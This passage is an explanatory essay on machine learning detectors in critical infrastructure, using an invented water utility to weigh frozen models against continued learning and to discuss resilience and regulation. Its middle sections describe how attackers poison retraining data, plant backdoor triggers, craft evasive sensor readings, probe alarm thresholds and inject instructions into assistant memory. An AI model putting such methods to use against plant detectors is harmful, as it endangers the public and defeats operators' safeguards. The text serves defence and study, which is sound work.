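# Machine learning components in critical information infrastructure: hardening, retraining after attack, and resilience

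## Learning components in critical systems and the ways they fail

Critical information infrastructure consists of the information and control systems whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services such as electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Much of it is operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as opening valves, balancing load on a power grid and timing traffic signals. A fault in OT can injure people.

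Engineers have traditionally programmed these systems with explicit rules, such as starting a pump when a tank falls below a set level or tripping a relay above a set current. Some plants now also contain learning components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data rather than from written rules. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a collection of examples. The examples go out of date as the plant changes, so the model needs new ones, and anyone who can influence the new examples can influence how the component behaves. How an operator should handle the need for new data and the risk it brings is disputed, and the answer depends partly on where in the plant the component sits.

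Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI use at each level. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally, balance load or keep the process in a known safe state. At level 2, where operators supervise a single process or line, models search the control system's data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff. At level 3, which covers a whole site, some models predict maintenance needs from the historian, the database of past plant readings, and others give operators recommendations. Large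 language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, as enterprise assistants and agents that may work on data exported from the plant network.

The list mixes established uses with potential ones, so it does not show what utilities run today. The stakes vary widely across these uses. A wrong output from a controller's model can directly affect the physical process, whereas a wrong answer from an enterprise assistant normally reaches a person first, unless the assistant is an agent with authority to act. CISA's broad definition of AI includes even ladder logic, the rule-based programming of industrial controllers. Ladder logic is not a learning component, because an engineer wrote its rules. For the same reason, it often serves as the fallback, the simpler automation or manual procedure that takes over when operators withdraw the learning component.

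### How behaviour changes in service

A conventional controller behaves the same way until somebody edits its program, whereas a learning component can change in several ways. The important difference between these ways is who checks a change before it takes effect.

The most conservative way to update a model is through approved releases. The supplier or the operator trains a new version away from the plant, tests it, approves it and installs it. The parameters stay constant between releases, so engineers call the model frozen. With scheduled retraining, software refits the model at fixed intervals to recent readings from the plant. Someone may still review the result, but if the review only checks accuracy on recent plant data, any fault in those data also affects the review. With online learning, the model updates in service as new data arrive, which leaves no natural point for a person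 to pause and review it.

A language-model assistant's behaviour can shift from week to week while its parameters stay frozen, because with each question it also receives material that changes, such as notes saved from earlier sessions, documents retrieved from company files and corrections typed in by operators. An operator whose change control covers only model files would record no change, even if the assistant's advice had altered considerably over a month. A supplier may also train a later version on users' ratings.

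### A water utility's detector

Take an invented water utility with sensors on its tanks, pumps and treatment works. An anomaly detector reads pressures, flows, tank levels and chlorine concentrations and alerts the control room when the readings do not fit together. It has no authority over pumps or valves. One common design for such a detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals from them. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well and strange ones badly. If $x_t$ is the list of readings at time $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ is the reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

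$$\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert > \tau .$$

The left side is the reconstruction error, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the engineers choose. A lower threshold catches more faults and intrusions but also causes more false alarms.

The utility retrains this model every month on the latest readings because demand changes with the seasons, pumps wear, and a new housing estate alters the flow through half the network. It also keeps its older fixed alarm limits, a high and a low bound for each sensor, which need no training or data. The utility has the learned detector because these limits miss any fault in which every reading is plausible on its own, such as a tank that fills while its inlet pump is off.

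### Drift and attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning and published a new draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and Davies, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new edition concentrates on agentic systems, which act through software tools, and NIST (2026) refers readers to a separate index of attacks on them.

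The draft uses "SI" where earlier US documents used "AI". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in official communications and non-statutory documents. Only the label has changed, and the draft's abstract otherwise repeats that of the March 2025 edition almost word for word. "SI" therefore does not imply superhuman ability, and a utility's modest anomaly detector can count as an SI system. The attack definitions below come from the March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

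Drift comes first because it can happen without an attacker. It is real change in the data or the process that makes a model less accurate. CISA uses the word for the model's loss of accuracy, while *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the change in the data that causes the loss. The paper adds that the usual scores, such as accuracy, measure performance only on the test data at hand, not over time or under attack. At the utility, drift might come from the new housing estate. Night-time flow rises, the old model reconstructs it badly, and the control room gets a false alarm every night. If tired staff respond by raising $\tau$, the detector starts to miss real leaks throughout the network, although the drift affected only one part of it.

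In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that a trained model misjudges, without changing the model. Such an input, called an adversarial example, closely resembles an ordinary one by some measure of distance but produces the output the attacker wants. An intruder who controls some of the utility's sensors would try to report values that the autoencoder reconstructs well but that do not match what the tank is doing. How hard this is depends on the intruder's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model and its training data in full, from black-box attackers, who can at most send queries and see answers, with a range of grey-box cases between them. Defences have generally worked poorly. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. The methods that have held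 up reduce accuracy or take more computing time.

Poisoning means corrupting the data, feedback or memory from which a model learns. Researchers described the first known case in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. The industrial version is close to the water-utility example. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) examines neural-network detectors that are retrained on operating data to keep up with drift. An attacker who has corrupted some sensors can fake their signals during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept a pattern that should raise an alarm. The retrained model then reconstructs this pattern well, the error stays under $\tau$, and the later attack goes undetected. Kravchik and colleagues built two algorithms for this attack and showed that both worked on synthetic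 and real industrial data. They claim to be the first to demonstrate such an attack on this kind of detector. Their research shows that the weakness exists but doesn't measure how often attackers exploit it.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training, but they also record attacks on a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service that kept learning from outsiders' input. Monthly retraining on plant data makes poisoning easier, because anyone who controls a sensor for a month controls part of the next training set without breaking into the computers where training happens.

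The attack on industrial detectors lets real attacks go undetected, which looks more like what their taxonomy calls an integrity violation, where the model fails in the particular way the attacker wants. They classify it instead as availability poisoning, which degrades a model on everything, and they note that monitoring ordinary performance scores usually exposes poisoning of that kind. But a detector that misses only one kind of attack can still score perfectly on a month of normal readings, so the utility's accuracy reports may not reveal the problem.

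The taxonomy has a separate category, indirect prompt injection, for instructions hidden in material that an assistant reads while working. These attacks are harder to distinguish from poisoning when the assistant has a memory. If it stores the planted text and rereads it for weeks, the text can keep influencing it, as poisoned training data would, until someone finds and deletes it.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only on a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Backdoors are typically harder to carry out than other attacks, because the attacker must both plant the behaviour in training and present the trigger in service. They are also hard to find.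 At the utility, the trigger could be an unusual but harmless combination of readings that suppresses the alarm. The model would pass acceptance tests, because no tester would think to include that combination. Vassilev and colleagues report that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

An attacker with access to the model files can change the parameters, the accompanying code or the settings without tampering with the data. This can happen on the operator's own machines or earlier, at a supplier. In the NIST taxonomy, it falls under model poisoning and supply-chain attacks. Digital signatures and access controls help, as they do with any software. But a valid signature shows only that the file is the one the supplier shipped, not that the supplier's data and training code were clean. Vassilev and colleagues call the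 design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

These failures differ in how long they last. Evasion stops when the attacker stops sending crafted inputs. Poisoning, backdoors and tampering change the model or its memory, and service stays degraded until someone notices and replaces what was changed. Drift also lasts until someone acts, but the usual remedy, retraining on fresh data, also gives attackers a chance to poison the model.

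### Measuring the damage

Resilience is the ability to limit loss of service under disruption, recover, and adapt afterwards. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) notes that the term has no single precise definition across fields and proposes a useful simplification, which is to follow the system's performance over time. In this model, a system plans, absorbs the damage, recovers and adapts. A first shock pushes performance below a failure threshold, where the system no longer provides its service. After the system adapts, performance stays above that threshold during a second shock.

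A single number can summarise the dip. Let $P^*(t)$ be normal performance and $P(t)$ actual performance at time $t$. The resilience loss over a disruption that begins at $t_0$ and ends at $t_1$ is the area between the two curves:

$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl[P^*(t) - P(t)\bigr]\,dt .$$

When performance is a percentage and time runs in days, the unit is the point-day, one percentage point lost for one day.

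Suppose the utility's detector normally catches 90% of faults and intrusions. After a poisoned retraining it catches 50%, and nobody notices for six days. Staff then switch to the fixed alarm limits, which catch 70%, and four days later engineers put a sound model back in service. The loss is

$$6 \times (90-50) + 4 \times (90-70) = 240 + 80 = 320 \text{ point-days}.$$

If staff had switched after one day, with the sound model still arriving on day ten, the loss would have been

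$$1 \times (90-50) + 9 \times (90-70) = 40 + 180 = 220 \text{ point-days}.$$

The repair takes the same time in both cases, so the entire saving of 100 point-days comes from switching sooner from the bad model to a mediocre substitute.

Switching can be a mistake, however, because staff must decide before they know whether the detector is faulty. Suppose they put probability $p$ on the detector being faulty in this way. Keeping it loses an expected $40p$ points a day, while the fixed limits lose 20 points a day whether or not the suspicion is right. Switching is therefore better once $p$ exceeds one half. If the fixed limits caught 85%, they would lose only 5 points a day, and switching would be better once $p$ exceeded one eighth. A better fallback therefore reduces the loss while it runs and also makes operators readier to use it on weak evidence.

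The measure counts six days at a loss of 40 points the same as twelve days at a loss of 20, although a utility that needs at least 60% detection would be below its failure threshold throughout the six days and never during the twelve. It also ignores false alarms, so a fallback that floods the control room with them may perform worse than its detection rate suggests. The area describes the detector, and the water supply may be unaffected for all ten days. Lost detection leads to lost service only if a fault or an intrusion occurs in that time, so point-days here measure exposure. The utility also cannot observe the fall in $P(t)$, because it sees only the alarms that sound, and a detector that misses half of all events can look like a week with few events.

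There are four main views on where an operator should put its effort. Advocates of frozen models would not let the model learn from live data, and would change it only through tested, approved releases. Advocates of continued learning reply that drift makes a frozen model less accurate over time. They would let the component keep learning, with limits on what data it accepts and how far an update can change it. A third group expects some attacks to succeed whatever the defence, and would focus on keeping known-good versions (stored models, with their data and settings, that the operator believes predate any compromise) and practising how to restore them. A fourth group would first make sure that trained staff and simpler equipment can keep the service running with the learning component switched off.

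## The case for frozen models and approved updates

An intruder who controls some of the water utility's sensors can send false readings to a frozen detector for a year without changing how it evaluates later readings. If the detector retrained every month, the same intruder could influence twelve training sets in that time. Freezing the model prevents this influence while a release is in service, even if nobody can tell the false readings from the true ones.

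The other argument for freezing concerns testing. Test results describe one particular set of parameters, and with a frozen model those are the parameters that run in the plant. Retraining weakens the link, even when the new data look much like the old. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other organisations, distinguish three sources of error that help to explain why. Let $f$ be the true relationship, $h_{\theta^*}$ the best approximation that the chosen type of model can express, $h_{\hat\theta}$ the best that the available data allow, and $h_{\theta'}$ the model that the training algorithm actually finds. Then

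$$f - h_{\theta'} = \underbrace{(f - h_{\theta^*})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(h_{\theta^*} - h_{\hat\theta})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{(h_{\hat\theta} - h_{\theta'})}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

If the plant has not changed, retraining does not change the approximation error. The estimation error changes because the new data are a different sample, and the optimisation error can change because the algorithm may reach a different solution. A retrained model can therefore match the old one's average accuracy and still miss a fault that the old one reliably detected.

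Delseny and colleagues consider only offline learning, in which training ends before the system enters service, and call this a reasonable first step towards certification. They leave out cybersecurity, so their paper supports the argument from testing but has no bearing on poisoning. They also cover only models trained on labelled examples, which excludes the utility's autoencoder. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which concerns US defence, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe learning in service as a kind of internal drift that they think calls for continued monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful version control. These requirements are less strict than freezing the model, though re-testing becomes burdensome if the model changes often.

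Time in service is also evidence of reliability, provided the model stays the same. If failures occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives $\lambda \approx 3/T$. A failure-free year of 8,760 hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about one failure in 2,900 hours, whereas a failure-free month rules out only rates above about one in 240. If a detector changes every month, its record can support only the monthly bound, unless engineers can show that successive versions behave alike. The calculation assumes steady operating conditions and accidental failures, so it is less reliable under drift and does not cover deliberate attacks.

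Freezing a model does not remove flaws introduced before release, such as a backdoor in the training data. To get the full benefit of freezing a language-model assistant, an operator would also have to switch off its memory and subject the documents it uses to the same approval process as the model.

### An approved update, step by step

Suppose the utility freezes its detector and replaces it once a year. Engineers first copy a fixed set of readings, say from January to December, and compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one reading. Training uses exactly this snapshot. CISA prefers designs in which the plant network pushes readings out, so that no outside system has standing access to the plant network. When the data must cross into business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and audited staging areas.

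A year-long snapshot also dilutes poisoning. An intruder who falsifies a sensor for one month controls a twelfth of that sensor's readings in the snapshot, but all of them if the model retrains on only the latest month. How much dilution helps depends on the attacker's skill. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) trained two simple detectors on data from a simulated treatment plant and corrupted the training labels in steps of 10%, up to 70%. Performance began to fall only after about half the labels were wrong when they chose labels at random, but fell earlier when they targeted particular labels. These percentages do not apply to the utility's autoencoder, because it has no labels to corrupt and an attacker would have to falsify the readings themselves.

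The engineers also record the provenance of the data: which sensor produced each reading, when technicians last calibrated that sensor, which machines passed the reading on, and who corrected or deleted anything. If the utility later learns that somebody had access to two level sensors in March, it can use these records to find which releases used those sensors' readings. The records do not show that a reading was true, since a sensor under an intruder's control can have an ordinary record.

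Engineers train the model on machines with no connection to the plant or the internet. They record the software versions, the settings and the random seed (the number that fixes the algorithm's random choices). A second team can then repeat the run and compare the results. If the two models differ by more than rounding error, the teams need to find out what on one of the machines caused the difference.

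Regression tests then check that the new version still does everything the old one did. Recent plant data make a poor test because any fault in them would affect both the training and the test. For medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A water utility could test on faults recorded at another company's works, so that an intruder in its own plant would have no influence over the test.

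A new release also needs enough test cases. A detector that misses 1% of one kind of fault would still pass 299 tests in a row about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the release must catch all of 299 cases. A utility is unlikely to have recorded that many real faults of one kind, so most of the cases would have to come from simulation. CISA recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, where crude simulations allow quick repetition, and then moving to more realistic systems that include actual control hardware but are not in production. The model should move to the live plant only after sufficient testing on those systems.

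The person who approves the model then signs it digitally by computing a hash of the release and signing the hash with a private key. Equipment in the plant refuses any release whose signature does not match. The signature should cover the model's parameters, the alarm threshold $\tau$, the input scaling and the surrounding code. Otherwise an intruder could leave the model untouched and raise $\tau$ until the alarm never sounds. The key should be on a different machine from the one that trains the model, so that breaking into the training machine does not also give an intruder the key.

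Many operators will buy the detector rather than train it, in which case the supplier carries out most of these steps. CISA advises operators to negotiate for explicit details of any AI features, a software bill of materials (a list of the product's components), and information on where the supplier hosts its models. The operator should also control the conditions for switching AI features on or off. Without terms like these, a utility could believe its model was frozen while the supplier updated it remotely.

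In parallel running, the new model reads live data and writes its alarms to a log, while the old model continues to alert the control room. This gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but a poor one of the detection rate, because real events are rare. If the plant has four events in a month, a model that detects only half of all events on average still has a one in sixteen chance of detecting all four. Engineers can add simulated faults to a copy of the live data to get more cases.

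The utility then releases the model to one treatment works or district before the rest, which limits the damage if the tests missed something. It keeps the previous version, with its threshold and software, so that staff can reinstall it. CISA likewise advises operators to maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore from a backup.

These steps take time. If a 12-month snapshot ends in December, the release trained on it enters service in April and the next release replaces it a year later, the model's training data will be 15 to 27 months old by then. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how quickly the plant changes. The utility will also need a faster route for urgent updates, and that route needs as much protection as the slow one. An attacker who could trigger a run of false alarms might push staff into approving a hurried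 release.

### Which rules bind

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, according to its disclaimer, and does not endorse frozen models. It recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. These thresholds would suit either a frozen model or one that keeps learning. The guidance also recommends that operators "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data" to reduce false alarms and missed events. The same passage calls for validation in simulated environments before deployment. Frequent approved releases would satisfy both recommendations, but learning directly in the live plant would be harder to reconcile with them. The agencies set no interval between updates, and they acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business systems rather than OT.

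The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III). Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and crafted inputs where appropriate. If a system continues to learn in service, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

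Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a model triggers a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that a system makes by learning in service do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For infrastructure components, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can require assessment by an outside body.

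*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools intended solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimisation have no safety function.

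Whether the utility's detector counts as a safety component depends partly on what the supplier sells it to do, so two utilities could run nearly identical models under different legal duties. A detector sold to warn of dangerous chlorine levels probably qualifies, while one sold to find leaks and cut pumping costs may not, unless its failure would put people at risk. According to recital 55 of the original Act, a detector intended solely for cybersecurity would not qualify.

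The transitional rule gives operators a legal incentive to postpone updates, which could include updates that would make their models harder to attack. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data within an unchanged design would end the exemption, so an operator who retrains risks losing it.

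US medical device law has a more developed procedure for planned changes. A December 2022 statute lets a manufacturer modify a device without a new application if the modification follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The FDA's current guidance, dated August 2025, is not binding. It recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, set acceptance criteria in advance, and assess the benefits and risks of the modifications.

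An authorised plan can cover both changes that people review one by one and changes that software installs automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one, it compares the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A series of small updates therefore cannot gradually lower the standard for later devices. A regulator of water or power companies could copy this approach. The difficulty would be setting the acceptance criteria, because a utility has far fewer confirmed faults to test against than a hospital has patients.

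Civil aviation keeps its own certification system. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through rules the Commission adopts under the regulation governing the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The Omnibus corrected that regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements fully into account. The offline-only scope that Delseny and colleagues chose reflects engineers' judgement about what they can certify first, and has no legal force.

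Neither the EU nor the FDA has a general requirement to freeze models. Under both, a provider can get a procedure for changing a model approved, instead of a fixed model. These laws therefore don't settle the matter in favour of freezing, though its advocates can still argue that a procedure is harder to assess than a fixed set of parameters.

### Attackers who study a fixed model

The main objection to freezing a model is that it gives attackers time. They can steal a copy, buy the same product or probe the one in service, and an evasion that works today will still work next month. Moradpoor and colleagues show how much performance a fixed detector can lose. They simulated the chlorination of drinking water, using hot water in place of chlorine, and recorded normal operation and attacks on the controller's settings and sensors. They used 120,000 records to train several detectors to distinguish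 attacks from normal operation, then altered the test records to mislead the trained detectors.

Moradpoor and colleagues scored the detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal record. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Their neural network fell from 0.99 to 0.72 under one method of altering the records and to 0.74 under another. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and 0.42 respectively. The network kept more of its accuracy as the alterations grew, and they conclude that it resists better, but under the first method its AUC was only 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. They altered recorded values directly with a general-purpose toolkit, which is easier than falsifying sensors in a running plant, so a real intruder might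 do less damage.

These results show that a fixed model is vulnerable, but they do not show that a changing one would be safer. A detector that retrains each month on similar data usually ends up close to its predecessor, so an evasion that worked one month may well work the next. Forcing attackers to start again would require changing the model so much that its old test results would mostly no longer apply. A fixed model also gives defenders time to test it. CISA recommends regular red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and with a frozen model they can attack the exact version in service. Someone must be made responsible for this testing because, as Kapusta and colleagues warn, a security team may check the software for familiar flaws while a safety board checks mechanical reliability, and neither may try crafted inputs.

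Advocates of frozen models propose to harden the model before release. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on the most damaging small changes they can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Here $x$ is a list of readings, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ measures the model's error. The inner step searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that increases the error most. The outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error under that change. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The model may also lose accuracy on ordinary data, because it has to classify everything close to an attack as an attack, including some normal readings.

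For the utility's autoencoder, a short calculation shows where the cost arises. Suppose that changing the readings by some amount changes the reconstruction by at most $L$ times that amount. An attacker who can alter the readings by up to $\varepsilon$ can then reduce the reconstruction error by at most $(1+L)\varepsilon$. To be certain of still catching everything that it caught before, the detector needs the lower threshold

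$$\tau' = \tau - (1+L)\,\varepsilon .$$

With $\tau = 10$, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the threshold falls to 8. Suppose that in normal operation the error exceeds 10 in 0.1% of readings and 8 in 1% of them, and that there are four genuine events a month. A detector that checks once a minute would then go from about 1.4 false alarms a day to about 14. Even if it catches every genuine event, the share of alarms that are genuine falls from about one in twelve to about one in 110. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, and that comparison could rule out a threshold of 8 here. Training can reduce $L$, but not much below 1, because an autoencoder that reproduces normal changes in its readings has to respond to them almost one for one.

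The calculation covers small changes to any of the readings. An intruder in a plant more often controls only a few sensors but can make them report any value. A model hardened against small changes to any reading may give little protection against a large change to one of them.

Results from power systems look more encouraging, though the evidence is thin. Moradpoor and colleagues describe a way to train load-forecasting models that, its developers claim with a theoretical proof, adds robustness without making forecasts worse. They also cite a comparison of defences across several power-system tasks. The best performers were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces realistic data and another learns to tell it from real data. Moradpoor and colleagues mention no test of either defence against attackers who knew of it and designed around it, the approach Tramèr and colleagues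 used to break earlier defences.

Limits on queries make it harder to study a model without a copy of it. If the detector displays its reconstruction error, every attempt shows whether the attacker is getting closer. If it shows only whether the alarm sounded, each attempt gives a yes or no. But ten such answers are enough in principle to locate one sensor's alarm point to about one part in a thousand, so a limit of a few hundred queries a day would achieve little. Control-room alarms offer better protection than the limit, because about half of those attempts would set one off. Neither stops somebody who has bought the same product and can test it at home. This is a particular problem when one supplier sells an identical model to many utilities.

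A second detector helps if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. If crafted readings get past each detector 30% of the time, and the two fail independently, they get past both only 9% of the time. But two models trained on the same readings tend to make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the figure stays at 30% while the second detector adds its own false alarms. The second detector should therefore use signals that the intruder is unlikely to control, such as the electrical load of the pumps measured on a separate circuit.

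Physical laws provide a check that needs no training data. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level, so

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}},$$

where $A$ is the tank's surface area, $h$ is the water level, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. If the area is 200 square metres, the inflow 180 cubic metres an hour and the outflow 108, the level should rise by 36 centimetres in an hour. A level sensor that shows no change is wrong, or one of the flow meters is. An engineer can write this rule in an afternoon, and nobody can poison it.

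Such rules detect only the problems they describe. Moradpoor and colleagues report an experiment on SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed, in which attackers increased false alarms from checks learned from data by up to 80%. Nine checks derived from the plant's design raised no false alarms under the same attacks but did not detect them. Similarly, the balance equation does not cover chlorine, and an intruder who controls the level sensor and both flow meters can report three false values that satisfy it. Wiring one of these instruments separately from the plant network would make that much harder.

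## The case for continued learning within limits

Under annual releases, a water utility can run for more than a year on a detector that was never trained on the night-time flow from its new housing estate. Attackers also change their methods between releases. Advocates of continued learning conclude that the detector has to change about as fast as the plant and the attackers' methods. They accept that some of its training data will be false and that nobody will find all of the false data, but they argue that engineers can still limit the damage, in the best cases with a certificate, a proof that an output or error stays within a bound for every attack of a stated size.

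### Filters and robust statistics

The problem first became familiar with spam filters, which retrain on incoming mail, including mail written by spammers. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked such a filter by sending it messages to learn from. Their proposed defence trains the filter with and without a candidate message, compares the two versions on mail already known to be spam or legitimate, and rejects the message if it makes the filter less accurate. Removing suspect data before training is called data sanitising.

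The utility could apply the same test to each week of readings, using a trusted collection of recorded faults. The test requires an extra training run per batch, and it misses poisoning that hides only one kind of attack unless the collection includes that kind. Small losses can also add up. If the rule allows a loss of half a percentage point, twelve batches that each lower the score by 0.4 points will all pass, for a total loss of 4.8 points. Comparing every new version with the last approved one, instead of with its immediate predecessor, catches this accumulated loss. Drift is harder to handle, because genuine readings taken after the housing estate opens may well lower the score on the old collection, and the test would then reject the data that the detector most needs.

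Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) used robust statistics, which are estimates that a minority of extreme values cannot move far, in detectors of unusual network traffic. Suppose the utility estimates normal night flow from eleven nights, ten at 40 cubic metres an hour and one that an intruder has falsified to 400. The mean is 73, but the median is still 40. An intruder must control about half the values to move a median as far as they like. However, with clean, normally distributed data, a median needs about 57% more observations than a mean for the same accuracy. A patient intruder who reports 45 on several nights can also shift the median slightly.

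### A trial on smart meters

Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) ran the closest test on utility data in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems), using hourly electricity readings from 200 houses between 2014 and 2016. Their detector reduces each day's readings to a ratio of two kinds of average, which stays fairly steady in normal use. It raises an alarm when the ratio's accumulated deviation crosses a threshold learned from past data. To poison the training data, they made 20–70% of the meters under-report by an average of 50 to 300 watts from April to June 2014, about an eighth of the two-year training period. The false readings widen the learned thresholds, so later theft can go undetected.

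Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee tried to prevent this by changing the loss function, the formula that determines how much each error counts when the software fits the threshold. If $s$ is the error at one data point and $\beta$ a chosen scale, the pull of that point on the result is

$$\psi_{\text{squared}} = s, \qquad \psi_{\text{Huber}} = \begin{cases} s & |s| \le \beta \\ \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(s) & |s| > \beta \end{cases}, \qquad \psi_{\text{Cauchy}} = \frac{s}{1+(s/\beta)^2}.$$

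With $\beta = 1$, a point with an error of 10 has a pull of 10 under squared error, 1 under the Huber loss and about 0.1 under the Cauchy loss. They proved that the pull is never greater under Cauchy than under Huber. In their tests, Cauchy left the least undetected theft, or tied for the least, at every strength of poisoning. They measured theft as lost revenue at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, so 120 meters that each under-report by 100 watts cost the supplier about $35 a day.

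The false alarm results support the opposite conclusion. The table gives the average number of days between false alarms for versions that also weight errors above and below the threshold differently. It counts a single false alarm in the test period as 364 days.

| Loss function | Poisoned training data | Clean training data |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 334 | 364 |
| Squared error | 365 | 364 |
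| Huber | 314 | 364 |
| Cauchy | 115 | 45.5 |

The Cauchy loss does worst when there has been no attack, probably because the largest deviations in clean data are genuine and a method that ignores them sets its thresholds too tight. Poisoning widens the thresholds again, which would explain why the Cauchy version gave fewer false alarms after an attack. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee recommend the weighted Huber loss because poisoning is rare, while the utility has to deal with false alarms all the time. The unweighted Huber loss also fell to 45.5 days on clean data.

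The proofs behind the "provable guarantees" in the paper's full title rank the loss functions by sensitivity but set no upper limit on the damage. The simulated attackers did not know which detector they faced, and the researchers fitted the thresholds once, to a fixed batch of data. The study therefore supports robust fitting as an improvement to retraining that takes little extra work, but it is weaker evidence about a detector that keeps updating while in use against an attacker who understands it.

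### Averaging across sites

Robust statistics also matter in federated learning, in which several utilities train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. If the server takes a plain average of the updates, one compromised site can move the shared model any distance by sending a large enough update. The server can instead take the median of each parameter, or discard the few highest and lowest values before averaging. With ten sites and two values discarded at each end, two compromised sites cannot push a parameter outside the range reported by the other eight.

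This protection requires honest sites to outnumber dishonest ones, and one supplier's compromised software could corrupt most of the sites at once. Honest sites must also resemble each other. If only one of the ten treats seawater, its updates will often be the extreme ones, and the server will discard the updates that would most improve the shared model for that plant.

### How far an attacker can move a detector

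For a simple detector, an exact limit is possible. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a detector that keeps the average of past data points, called the centroid, and raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a radius $r$ from it. The detector learns from the points it accepts. An attacker who wants it to accept a forbidden point $A$ sends points just inside the radius, in the direction of $A$. Each one moves the centroid a little closer to $A$, until $A$ falls inside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker always knows the algorithm and its current state, so their limits do not depend on secrecy.

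Let $D_i$ be the distance the centroid has moved towards $A$ after $i$ attack points, measured in radii. Suppose first that the detector started with $n$ points and never forgets any. The $k$-th attack point lies one radius from the current centroid and becomes one of $n+k$ points in the average, so it moves the centroid by $1/(n+k)$. Adding these steps gives

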